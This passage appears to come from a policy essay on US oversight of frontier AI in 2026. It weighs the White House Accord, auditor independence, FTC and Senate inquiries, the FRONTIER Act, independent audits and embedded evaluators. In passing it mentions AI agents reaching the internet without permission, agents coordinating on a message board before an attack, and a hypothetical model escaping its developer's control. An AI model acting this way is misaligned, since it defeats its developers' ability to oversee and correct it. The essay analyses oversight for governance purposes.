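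Leung's role in Britain suggests that an agency can be close to political leaders and still publish, as UK AISI continues to do. The informality of the American arrangement is more worrying than the closeness. If an official phones to ask for a change, Congress may never find out. A written reporting line, with a rule that only the centre's scientists can change its findings, would allow the same influence with less risk.

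### What companies promised in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, each company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

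1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

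The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord creates no penalties or certification process and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also does not name the auditors, and according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it does not set a single testing method.

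The company's own board has the final check on compliance. The Associated Press reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. In December the signatories accepted deadlines for each company to have an auditor, but outsiders cannot tell from those deadlines whether the auditor is any good.

Auditors can also limit themselves to checking that a company's controls work as the company intended. Suppose a company's main control is for staff to review one in every thousand sessions in which its AI agents work alone. If the auditor confirms that staff review that many and fix whatever they find, the company could pass even if an agent broke into a hospital's network in a session they didn't review. A stricter auditor would ask whether one in a thousand was enough, but the Accord has no common standard that would require this.

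Each company can presumably choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is a good one, even though her firm sells AI assessments and might benefit from stricter rules for auditors.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the government's Super Intelligence Force, gave a partial answer in the October interview in which he suggested outside auditors. He said the government wouldn't "just sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. A company could be punished under these laws after its model had hurt someone, but they wouldn't help officials find out beforehand that an audit had been too easy.

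### Investigations by the FTC and the Senate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Senate can investigate developers without relying on testing agreements. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Axios also reported that earlier in September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack.

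The FTC can demand documents, and Senate committees can issue subpoenas, so a company can't end an investigation by refusing to cooperate. Either body could ask why OpenAI's staff didn't pass on the warnings of May and June, a question METR and Redwood's investigation didn't cover. The FTC could also act if a company falsely told customers it followed the Accord, because deceiving customers is already illegal.

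But investigators usually start work after something has gone wrong, and they don't routinely test unreleased models. They would still need CAISSI, or a similar body, to tell them whether a company's technical explanation made sense.

The FTC's independence is also in doubt. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep America ahead in AI and reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Ferguson can bring the FTC's legal powers to the Force's work, but he may find it awkward to pursue companies that his other job requires him to help.

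Congress will probably investigate more in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hawley's party will lose control of Senate committees in January, so his inquiry may need Democratic support to keep its current powers.

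House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress. It will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. It could have the same problem as the testing agencies, because it would rely partly on companies to explain their own failures.

### Which reforms would fill the gaps?

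The four main proposals would fill different gaps:

| Reform | Access that developers can't withdraw | Skilled staff | Freedom to report | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law and more money for the centre | No | Yes | Partly, by making the centre harder to close | No |
| The FRONTIER Act | Yes, for licensed verifiers at the largest developers | Only if enough good verifiers exist | Partly, through redacted public audits | Yes, when a catastrophe is imminent |
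| Independent audits under private contracts | No | Yes, but auditors are scarce | Depends on the contract | No |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | No, though access could be very deep | Yes, but evaluators are scarce | Depends on the contract | No |

### A law and a bigger budget for the centre

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would give the centre the legal standing it lacks and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Obernolte has said the centre probably needs close to that much, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, has told lawmakers it would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

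A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a legal basis but only $20 million. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted more, but that a House rule limits how much a committee can add. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money the centre could do something similar to its current work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

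A centre with more money would still have to ask developers for their models. Under the June draft, it would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate systems and monitor progress, but companies could ignore it. Even so, the extra money would be worth spending, because better testers find more flaws, as Britain's have done. The amount is also small, since $100 million is less than the cost of training one frontier model.

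The narrower bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with delaying a profitable model. Some lawmakers have considered the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and supercomputers. A move would take up the centre's time when it was already short of staff, and wouldn't protect it from a White House determined to control it, because the president also appoints the energy secretary.

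### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system with a new under secretary of commerce in charge of it. Like the state laws, it would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would add duties as companies got larger:

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
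|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed verifier ongoing access |

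The licensed verifiers would be private organizations that assess whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. They could see unredacted records "at any time", which no American tester can now demand. Unlike the three state laws, the bill also treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

If a verifier found that an unreleased model kept escaping its developer's control and concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could temporarily stop the company from developing the model, releasing it or using it internally. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $300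 million for a single violation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is also meant to stop verifiers from going easy on their clients. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives verifiers a strong incentive to speak up, but it could also lead them to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

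The bill would add auditor and verifier fees and a new government office, and it might slow releases. Its opponents could fairly object that it would create de facto licensing. Although the bill requires licenses only for verifiers and lets developers release models without permission, a company might not dare to release a model that its verifier disliked, knowing that an emergency order could follow. The bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, and for most models, two careful verifiers could disagree about whether they do.

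The limits on emergency orders address much of this objection. The secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress would receive every order. The Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models in June with far fewer safeguards. If officials are going to stop some models anyway, companies are better off with published rules and a deadline.

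Fathom, a non-profit that supports the bill, worries that it gives officials too little power. Fathom (2026) asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A modest version would let the under secretary order a specific fix by a specific date. This power would make the bill more useful for ordinary failures, such as a test server with an open internet connection, but it would also strengthen the licensing objection.

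Another gap in the bill is that the under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them. A small company that built a dangerous biology model with little computing power would remain outside the law until Congress amended it. The new office could also face the same political pressure as CAISI, because the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary.

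### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for audits. Auditors would check companies' safety claims using private records, staff interviews and the inner workings of models. The audits would cover the whole company, including security and the internal use of models, because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

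The paper describes four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information and makes them less dependent on what the company tells them. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

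Even at the second level, a determined company might fool its auditors. But many failures don't involve deception. At OpenAI, staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who interviewed those staff might have noticed that their warnings weren't reaching the leaders responsible for incidents.

The paper proposes rules on independence that the Accord lacks. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The paper answers Desai's question directly by proposing that a non-profit body with government-approved standards oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. This body would resemble the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

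Companies would have to pay for audits, spend staff time on them, and show their secrets to more people. The best objection is that good auditors are scarce. If several large companies all need one by the same deadline, some may settle for a checklist, a danger that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. With too few auditors, one firm's mistake could also affect several developers at once, as happened to Irregular's clients in 2026. And an audit can go out of date within days of a change to the model, so their paper recommends continuous monitoring, which needs even more staff.

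Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI, and might gain from a larger market for audits. This is less of a concern because their recommendations would also impose strict rules on that market.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but for an outside organization. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to the idea in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

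Evaluators who worked at a developer's offices every day could see near misses and internal models that an annual auditor would not. METR and Redwood learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents in six days on its premises. If they had been based there permanently, they might have seen the agents' message board before the attack instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

The direct costs, mostly desks, computers and security checks, would be small for companies of this size. The evaluators' organizations would give up more, because people with these skills could otherwise be testing several companies' models. Developers would also have to trust outsiders with plans that competitors would want to see.

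The main objection to placing evaluators inside a company is that the company can still remove them. Evaluators who share an office with the company's engineers may also come to think as they do, a subtler form of regulatory capture. Companies could reduce both risks by letting evaluators take urgent findings straight to CAISSI and by agreeing to explain any removal publicly.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. CAISI could check the evaluators' work by repeating a sample of their tests, using classified information that private firms lack. This would cost less than running every test itself, but the centre would still need access to the models.

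### What can pass after the elections?

None of these proposals for the centre or for frontier oversight had become law by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that bills covering most of the June draft cleared the House Science Committee over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that point Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Bills that miss that date lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

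The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its two authors may stop working together. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had already criticized a similar provision in the June draft, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

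On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill that would let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues say Trahan may go ahead without him. Doing so would strengthen the bill's text but could lose the Republican votes it needs.

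Democrats can't pass it alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 votes there and 290 in the House, 11 and 31 more than they have. Other bills face the same arithmetic:

- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a process led by NIST for testing and verifying models.
- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
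- A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a new federal agency.

More money for CAISSI has a better chance, because it has support in both parties and Congress could include it in a spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. As a condition of the money, lawmakers could require the centre to publish a summary of each test once the model is on sale. The centre would then have more staff and more freedom to report, but developers could still refuse to give it their models.
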